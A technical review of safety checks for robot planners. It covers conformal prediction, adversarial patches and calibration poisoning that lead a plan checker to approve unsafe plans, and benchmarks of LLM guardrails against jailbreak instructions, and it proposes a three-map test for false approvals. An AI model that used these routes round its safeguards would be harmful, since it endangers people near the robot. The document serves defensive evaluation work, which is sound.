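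Fixed safety margins can make a robot's path longer than necessary. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose wider margins near obstacles and narrower ones in open space, then calibrated the result. In simulated buildings with faulty sensing, their version succeeded in 91.5% of trials and lengthened paths by 4.5%, compared with 87.8% and 12.2% for standard conformal prediction.

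### An attack that removes "person" from the set

Now suppose an attacker uses a printed patch to lower the score for "person" in the doubtful cell from 0.18 to 0.02. The other scores rise to 0.72 for "free" and 0.26 for "box". The software still keeps every label with a score of at least 0.15, so the set becomes "free" and "box". The most cautious label in it is "box", which triggers no ban, so the checker wrongly approves the plan.

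The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the ranking argument requires the new environment to come from the same source as the 99 calibration environments. None of those contained the patch. Adding attacks to the samples would help only against the attacks that were added, as with perception contracts.

Even ordinary changes in the environment can reduce coverage. When Sundarsingh and colleagues varied the number and position of the trees and tested at dusk and dawn, the share of environments in which every prediction set contained the true label fell from 90.16% to 80.33%, though missions still succeeded 93.44% of the time. Feliren and colleagues calibrated robots that follow written directions, using a single worst-case score per route. Coverage of whole routes was almost exactly on target when the test routes came from the same buildings as the calibration routes, but it missed the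 target in five of six comparisons in new buildings.

Other assumptions exclude several more kinds of map corruption:

| What goes wrong | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| A patch or sign lowers the score for "person" | The environment is like the calibration ones |
| No laser pulse or depth reading comes back from the person | Every occupied cell in range produces a reading |
| The robot misjudges its own position | The robot's position is known |
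| Someone walks into the hallway after the check | Objects and people stay where they are |

The second row is the most serious for the office. If the sensor returns nothing from a cell within range, the planner treats the cell as free, and there is no score for "person" to calibrate. Sundarsingh and colleagues state this exclusion and list uncertainty in the sensor itself as future work.

### Attacks on coverage, set size and calibration

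Small changes to an image can break a conformal guarantee. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked a standard classifier of small images. As the permitted change grew from zero, the share of prediction sets containing the true label quickly fell to nearly 0%, even though the changes were too small for a person to notice.

An attacker can also make the sets too large. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that such sets may still contain the truth but become much less useful. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) is designed to enlarge the sets without knowledge of the defender's threshold. Against a plan checker, it could add "person" to the label sets of empty cells and make the checker refuse safe plans. Inflating the sets could also delay the robot's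 decisions in a system like *CovNav* (2026), where a language model answers quickly when conformal prediction shows little uncertainty and reasons at length when it shows a lot.

An attacker with access to the calibration data wouldn't need to alter the scene. Suppose they removed the hardest environments, and the calibrated score fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The software would then keep only labels with a confidence of at least 0.50, and the doubtful cell would be labelled only "free". Defences against altered images don't address this. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, for example, assume that the calibration data are clean.

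### Making the sets robust

Robust conformal prediction is designed to keep the true label in the prediction set even when an attacker changes the input, as long as the change stays within a stated limit. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues introduced such a method in 2022 after showing that standard prediction sets fail under attack. For each label, the software calculates the highest score the label could have had before the attack and compares it with the threshold.

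Suppose a proof shows that no permitted attack in the office can lower a score by more than 0.16. The 0.02 score for "person" could then have been 0.18 before the attack, so "person" stays in the set and the ban holds. But the clear floor's score of 0.03 for "person" could have been 0.19, so the software has to treat that cell as a person too, and the robot can't go anywhere. A tighter limit on the attacker, or a network that gives clear floor a much lower score for "person", would allow more movement.

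Finding the limit for a neural network is the difficult part. A common approach, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and combines the results, which change much more slowly than the result for a single image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski count the share of noisy copies in which a label passes a threshold. In their main image tests, they calibrated the threshold so that the true label usually passes in at least 60% of copies. To allow for an attack, they lower this requirement to

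Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.60) − r/σ),

where r is the largest total change the attacker can make to the image, σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If r equals σ, a label needs to pass in only 23% of copies, and if r is twice σ, in only 4%. More labels meet these weaker requirements, so the sets grow.

The method also takes a lot of computation. It needs about 150 noisy copies of each picture, though earlier methods needed thousands. If a detector took 20 milliseconds per copy and processed them one after another, 150 copies would take 3 seconds, long enough for a person to walk almost 5 metres. With 2,000 copies and a 90% target, one earlier method returned all 1,000 labels in the ImageNet collection. Two other papers reduce the computation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose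 outputs can change only at a limited rate, so the bound follows from the network's design. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy, but an attacker could break the guarantee if the noise were fixed instead of random.

These guarantees also cover only attacks much weaker than those a robot could face. If r equals σ and σ is 0.25, one of the paper's settings, the attacker can change a single colour value in one pixel by a quarter of its range, or spread a similarly small total change over the image. A sheet of paper with a word on it changes thousands of pixels by far more. The guarantees also don't cover missing laser returns or a wrong position estimate. Robust sets can therefore protect against subtle changes to a camera image, but not yet against patches, signs and mirrors.

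### Recalibrating while the robot moves

Another approach adjusts the threshold as the surroundings change. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the robot's observations to a larger model, which returns the correct labels and safety distances after a short delay. The next label sets grow if a recent one missed the true label and shrink otherwise. Over a long run, this moves the miss rate towards the target.

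CoSMO also works when new labels are added, because it measures the distance between a cell's image vector and each label's text vector, and that distance doesn't depend on how many labels there are. Softmax scores have to add up to 1, so adding a label changes all the other scores and invalidates the old threshold.

The researchers ran 2,195 simulated searches through homes and ended a search whenever the robot came too close to an object for its type:

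| Method | Ended by coming too close | Reached every target |
|---|---|---|
| No semantic safety | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Top label only | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO with perfect feedback | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO with feedback from Grounding DINO | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Largest safety distance for every object | 8.9% | 8.7% |

On a real four-legged robot, the top label was correct 58.06% of the time, while the label sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, just above the 90% target. The robot still came too close in 5 of 30 trials, so meeting the coverage target doesn't guarantee safe movement.

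CoSMO's treatment of empty sets would be dangerous in a plan checker. When no known label is close enough, the set is empty, and the system adds no safety distance for that cell and relies on ordinary obstacle avoidance. Hazards the system has not yet learned about produce empty sets, and an attacker could cause one by making an object look unlike any known label. A plan checker should treat an empty set as an unknown hazard and refuse the plan.

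Recalibration also depends on accurate feedback. If the same patch fooled both the robot's model and the larger one, the software would count a wrong set as correct and might shrink later sets. Because the guarantee is an average over many steps, the system could meet its 90% target even if all its misses occurred when a person was nearby.

### Refusing plans that rest on doubtful perception

Kim and colleagues' 2026 proposal for modular guardrails describes a checker that responds directly to uncertainty in perception. A monitoring layer estimates how far to trust each detection. A "decision gate" blocks plans that are too risky and asks for a new plan or asks the user for clarification, and an "action gate" limits the robot's movements as it carries out an approved plan.

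In one example, a warehouse robot might mistake a glass container for a plastic one and grip it too hard. The monitor compares the detector's label with depth readings and earlier images. If they conflict with the label, the decision gate can stop any plan that relies on it. Unlike a confidence threshold, this comparison can also catch mistakes the detector makes with high confidence.

Kim and colleagues recommend passing on more than a single confidence score. If the monitor reports that an object's position is uncertain by 8 centimetres in one direction and 2 in another, the action gate can add clearance only where it is needed. They also want the two gates to coordinate, because gates set conservatively without regard to each other may together block nearly everything. They present no experiments, and they acknowledge that a monitor built on a large general-purpose model may share training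 data, and therefore mistakes, with the model it checks.

Simulations by Feliren and colleagues suggest how often such a gate might interrupt people. Their robot asked for help when the set of possible next moves was too large, and the simulator always supplied the right one:

| When the robot asked | Share of steps with a request | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 possible moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
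| More than 8 possible moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 possible move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Real helpers make mistakes and take time to answer, so the benefits would probably be smaller. But a person near the robot can see whether the hallway is empty, which gives the checker evidence that doesn't come from the map.

A person missing from the map has no low score to trigger a refusal. For the office rule, the gate could therefore require evidence of absence for every cell j in a region before the robot enters:

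the robot has a recent reading for j, and "person" is not in the label set of j.

A cell without a reading would then block the plan instead of counting as free. This would stop a plan that ran through the person who returned no laser pulses, unless other readings made the space look empty, as a mirror can. It would also keep the robot out of the hallway whenever a cupboard door hid part of the floor, until the robot found a spot where it could see behind the door.

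## Measuring false approvals

A designer choosing between these defences needs to know how often a plan checker approves an unsafe plan because its map is wrong. Published tests of robot guardrails mostly measure instead how often a guardrail stops a harmful request when its description of the scene is accurate.

### What current guardrail tests cover

The broadest comparison so far is the October 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which supplied the checking times and some of the failure rates for RoboGuard and competing guardrails. It pairs the 300 unsafe household instructions, which cover ten kinds of risk, with 300 safe ones. A simulated robot with 17 basic skills carries them out in more than 80 floor plans of AI2-THOR, a household simulator. Every guardrail runs on the same simulated robot, so the results are comparable.

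The researchers ran everything with two planners. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, using the versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard that read only text and act before planning:

| Guardrail | Never intervened | Harmful outcome occurred | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.91% | – |
| Llama Guard | 40.31% | 17.69% | 2.68% |
| EMBGuard | 32.06% | 17.47% | 18.06% |
| RoboGuard | 92.67% | 23.70% | 3.34% |
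| AgentSpec | 79.86% | 31.56% | 3.68% |
| RoboSafe | 22.54% | 15.07% | 74.92% |
| MADRA | 47.91% | 24.60% | 5.67% |

As with GPT-4o, the other planner, RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked most of the safe instructions.

The jailbreaks change only the instruction, so the ranking might be different for attacks on the map. When the checkers also received the robot's camera image, Llama Guard missed 55% of attacks instead of 40%, and EMBGuard missed 65% instead of 32%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of harmless household objects dilutes the warning signs in the wording. If the request were innocent and the map false, the picture might be the only evidence of danger, and the versions with images could miss fewer attacks.

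### The closest test with an altered map

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, came closest to testing a formal checker on a false description of the scene. Their system, VIRF, uses a logical reasoner to check each step of a plan against safety rules and a scene description. For the main results, on 210 kitchen tasks, they used a description that people had verified by hand, and no final plan contained a hazardous action. Their perception software was only 76.3% accurate on 30 scenes, so the perfect result can't be expected to hold when the robot builds the description itself.

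A separate test used altered descriptions in three scenarios. One listed a plate as both plastic and metallic, another marked the contents of a spray bottle as unknown, and the third omitted the knife from a task that required slicing a tomato. VIRF responded safely in every trial by questioning the user or refusing the task.

These are the easier kinds of error. Logic can detect the contradiction, the unknown value is already marked as unknown, and the robot can't slice a tomato without a knife. If the map consistently listed a metal plate as plastic, the reasoner would find nothing wrong. Nobody appears to have published a test of a formal plan checker with that kind of error, a plausible false entry that hides a hazard. PerceptTwin's toy "bomb" had a consistent false label, but the judge was a language model and the label made it stricter.

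### Predicted safe, actually unsafe

In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues propose measuring how often a safety checker predicts that an unsafe action is safe. They found no public benchmark that does this. The measurement requires three records from the same run: the predicted risk, the checker's decision, and what happened when the robot acted.

The count of such cases can be divided by two different totals:

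miss rate = unsafe plans approved / all unsafe plans,

risk per approval = unsafe plans approved / all plans approved.

Suppose a checker approves every safe plan and 10% of unsafe ones. In ordinary use, 20 of 1,000 plans might be unsafe. The checker would approve 2 of them and all 980 safe plans, so 0.2% of the approved plans would be unsafe. In a test where 500 of the 1,000 plans are unsafe, the same checker would approve 50 of them and all 500 safe plans, so 9.1% of the approved plans would be unsafe. Papers should therefore give the denominator of any rate they publish, and if it is the number of approved plans, also the share of tested plans that were unsafe.

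Measuring false approvals requires a definition of "unsafe". In the standard benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used for their verifier, "unsafe" mostly means that the robot could not carry out a step, for instance because a precondition was missing. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that the verifier catches plans that would harm people.

### Why attack success rate can't locate the fault

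RoboGuard's benchmark results are hard to interpret. It intervened in about 7% of the attacked episodes, yet the harmful outcome was 18 percentage points less common than with no guardrail. Even if every intervention had prevented harm, interventions would explain only about 7 of those 18 points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, but they define a missed attack as one in which the guardrail never intervened, which seems to rule out replanning in those attacks. The two rates alone don't show what prevented the rest of the harm.

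Attack success rate also does not show why an attack succeeded. A harmful plan may pass because the map is false, the language model wrote the wrong formula, or the checker did not receive everything the robot would do. Taheri and colleagues had to review individual cases to attribute the failures they observed to wrong formulas.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, demonstrated the third cause with RoboGuard's unmodified verifier. They gave a planner and RoboGuard 14 tasks on fixed maps, some with a construction area on the way to a laboratory. RoboGuard wrote a formula banning the construction area. In two cases, the planner proposed going to the laboratory without listing the construction area on the way, and the verifier approved the plan even though the map and the formula were both right. Five other cases produced no verdict because the planner and the verifier used different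 formats for the `inspect` command.

The office example has the same weakness. If the planner proposes only `goto(storage room)`, the plan satisfies G ¬goto(hallway), even though the only route runs through the hallway. Expanding each command into its full route before the check would fix this, but better perception would not.

### Testing each plan with three maps

A test can separate these causes by giving the checker the same unsafe plan three times, with the true map, the map the robot normally builds, and the map it builds under attack. The tester determines beforehand from the real scene that the plan is unsafe, so every approval is an error. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) is a partial precedent. It scores a robot's perception, planning and action separately, and compares the objects the robot perceived with the simulator's records.

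Here are invented results for 100 unsafe plans:

| True map | Normal map | Map under attack | Plans | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | 57 | No failure |
| Rejected | Rejected | Approved | 28 | The attack caused the approval |
| Rejected | Approved | Approved | 8 | Ordinary perception error was enough |
| Rejected | Approved | Rejected | 2 | The attack happened to cancel a perception error |
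| Approved | Approved | Approved | 4 | Wrong formula or incomplete check |
| Approved | Rejected | Rejected | 1 | A map error happened to hide a fault in the checker |

The attack success rate is 40%, because 40 of the 100 unsafe plans passed under attack. The attack caused 28 of those failures (70%), ordinary perception caused 8 (20%), and rule translation or checking caused 4 (10%). Protecting the sensors perfectly against attack would still leave 14 unsafe plans approved, because 14 pass with the normal map.

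The checker approved 5 unsafe plans with the true map, 14 with the normal one and 40 under attack. The attack caused 28 false approvals and removed 2, for a net increase of 26. Comparing only the totals would therefore understate how many it caused.

Someone who knows the rules can further divide the failures with the true map by writing the correct formula by hand and rerunning the check. If the checker now rejects the plan, the translation was wrong. If it still approves the plan, the likely cause is a hidden step like the one in the laboratory tasks, or a bug.

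The plan has to stay the same in all three runs. If the planner also reads the attacked map, it may propose a different plan, and the verdicts will no longer be comparable. But a false map can mislead the planner too, so the tester should also run the complete system on ordinary requests that become unsafe only because of what the map leaves out.

Language models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so a formula that changes between runs could look like the effect of an attack. Repeating each check several times with the same map shows how often the verdict changes by itself.

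*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) suggests a further control. It tested whether robots notice that moving an object has made a task dangerous, using 143 sets of three matched scenes: a safe one, a trap such as a heavy object resting on something the robot will remove, and a control with the same objects rearranged harmlessly. Five robot control models triggered the hazard in 83.4% of trap scenes on average. The harmless rearrangement helped show whether the danger or just the unfamiliar layout caused a failure. A map test could likewise include a change to the scene that is as noticeable as the attack but leaves every safety-relevant fact the same. If the verdict changed just as often, the attack's particular content would not explain the change.

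### Refusals, alarms and recovery

Repeating the same three runs with 100 safe plans measures false refusals. Task completion is a poor substitute for this test because robots fail for many reasons besides refusals. With no guardrail, the DeepSeek robot completed only 61.87% of the benchmark's safe tasks.

A tester should also record whether the system detected the attack, and when. Suppose that in the invented results, an alarm stops the robot before it moves in 30 of the 40 falsely approved runs. The checker's miss rate is still 40%, but only 10 unsafe plans go ahead. An alarm after the robot has entered the hallway would help clean up the map but would come too late to protect the person there.

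Recovery time should run from the end of the attack until the checker again gives the right verdict, since a wrong label may stay in the map long after the alarm stops. Some runs may never recover, because the robot doesn't return to the mislabeled place. Leaving these runs out makes the average recovery time much too short. If three of ten runs recover in about two minutes and seven are still wrong after half an hour, the reported result should be "three of ten within 30 minutes", not "two minutes".

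### What small samples support

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
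| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

RoboGuard's 35 physical trials without a failure belong in the third row only if they were independent. According to *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, they consisted of seven harmful behaviours, each worded in five ways. If the wording made no difference, there were effectively seven trials, and the limit is 35%. The correct limit is probably between that and the third row's. VIRF's three altered scenarios are closer to the first row, however often the researchers repeated them.

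The share of failures due to each cause is even less certain than the failure rate. In the three-map example, 4 of the 40 failures (10%) came from the formula or the check, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 24%. A designer could not safely conclude from this that rule translation was a minor problem.

These limits don't apply to attacks that nobody tried, such as a mirror when every trial used a printed patch. For a single kind of attack, Liu and colleagues recommend in their survey searching for the positions, layouts and lighting in which it works, rather than averaging over them. The result is the worst case the tester found, and the tester should not report it as an average rate.

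### From simulation to a real building

Thousands of trials are practical only in simulation, and some simulated results carry over to real robots better than others. The verdict with the true map depends only on the map, the rules and the plan, so the checker does the same calculation for a simulated office and a real one if their maps match. Results with the other two maps also depend on cameras, lighting, reflections and the robot's movement, which a simulator may reproduce badly.

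Physical trials can also be easier than simulated ones. The RoboGuard paper attributes the system's better result on the real robot to the harder scenes that were possible in simulation. In the EnvTrap study, a defence that predicts the consequences of each action cut triggered hazards by 76.3 percentage points in simulation and 62.9 on physical robots. These results are encouraging, but the defence addresses rearranged objects rather than false map entries.

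A simulator also limits which hazards a test can include. Wu and colleagues point out that AI2-THOR has no children and no raw meat, and that it can't change a bottle's appearance to show that it contains bleach. The October guardrail benchmark uses the same simulator, so it can't test a rule about keeping knives away from a child.

The simulator's own records can be wrong too. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) examines tampered object models that developers might download from public libraries. A robot can handle such an object well in simulation but drop the real one, and testing in the same simulator doesn't reveal the fault. In the three-map test, an error like this would corrupt the "true" map that the tester judges everything else against.

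It makes sense to run thousands of true-map checks in simulation and save physical trials for testing perception. Testers can get more out of the physical trials by recording the robot's sensor data in the actual building and replaying each recording through several versions of the mapping software. Someone still has to walk through the building and write down where the people and hazards were during the recording.
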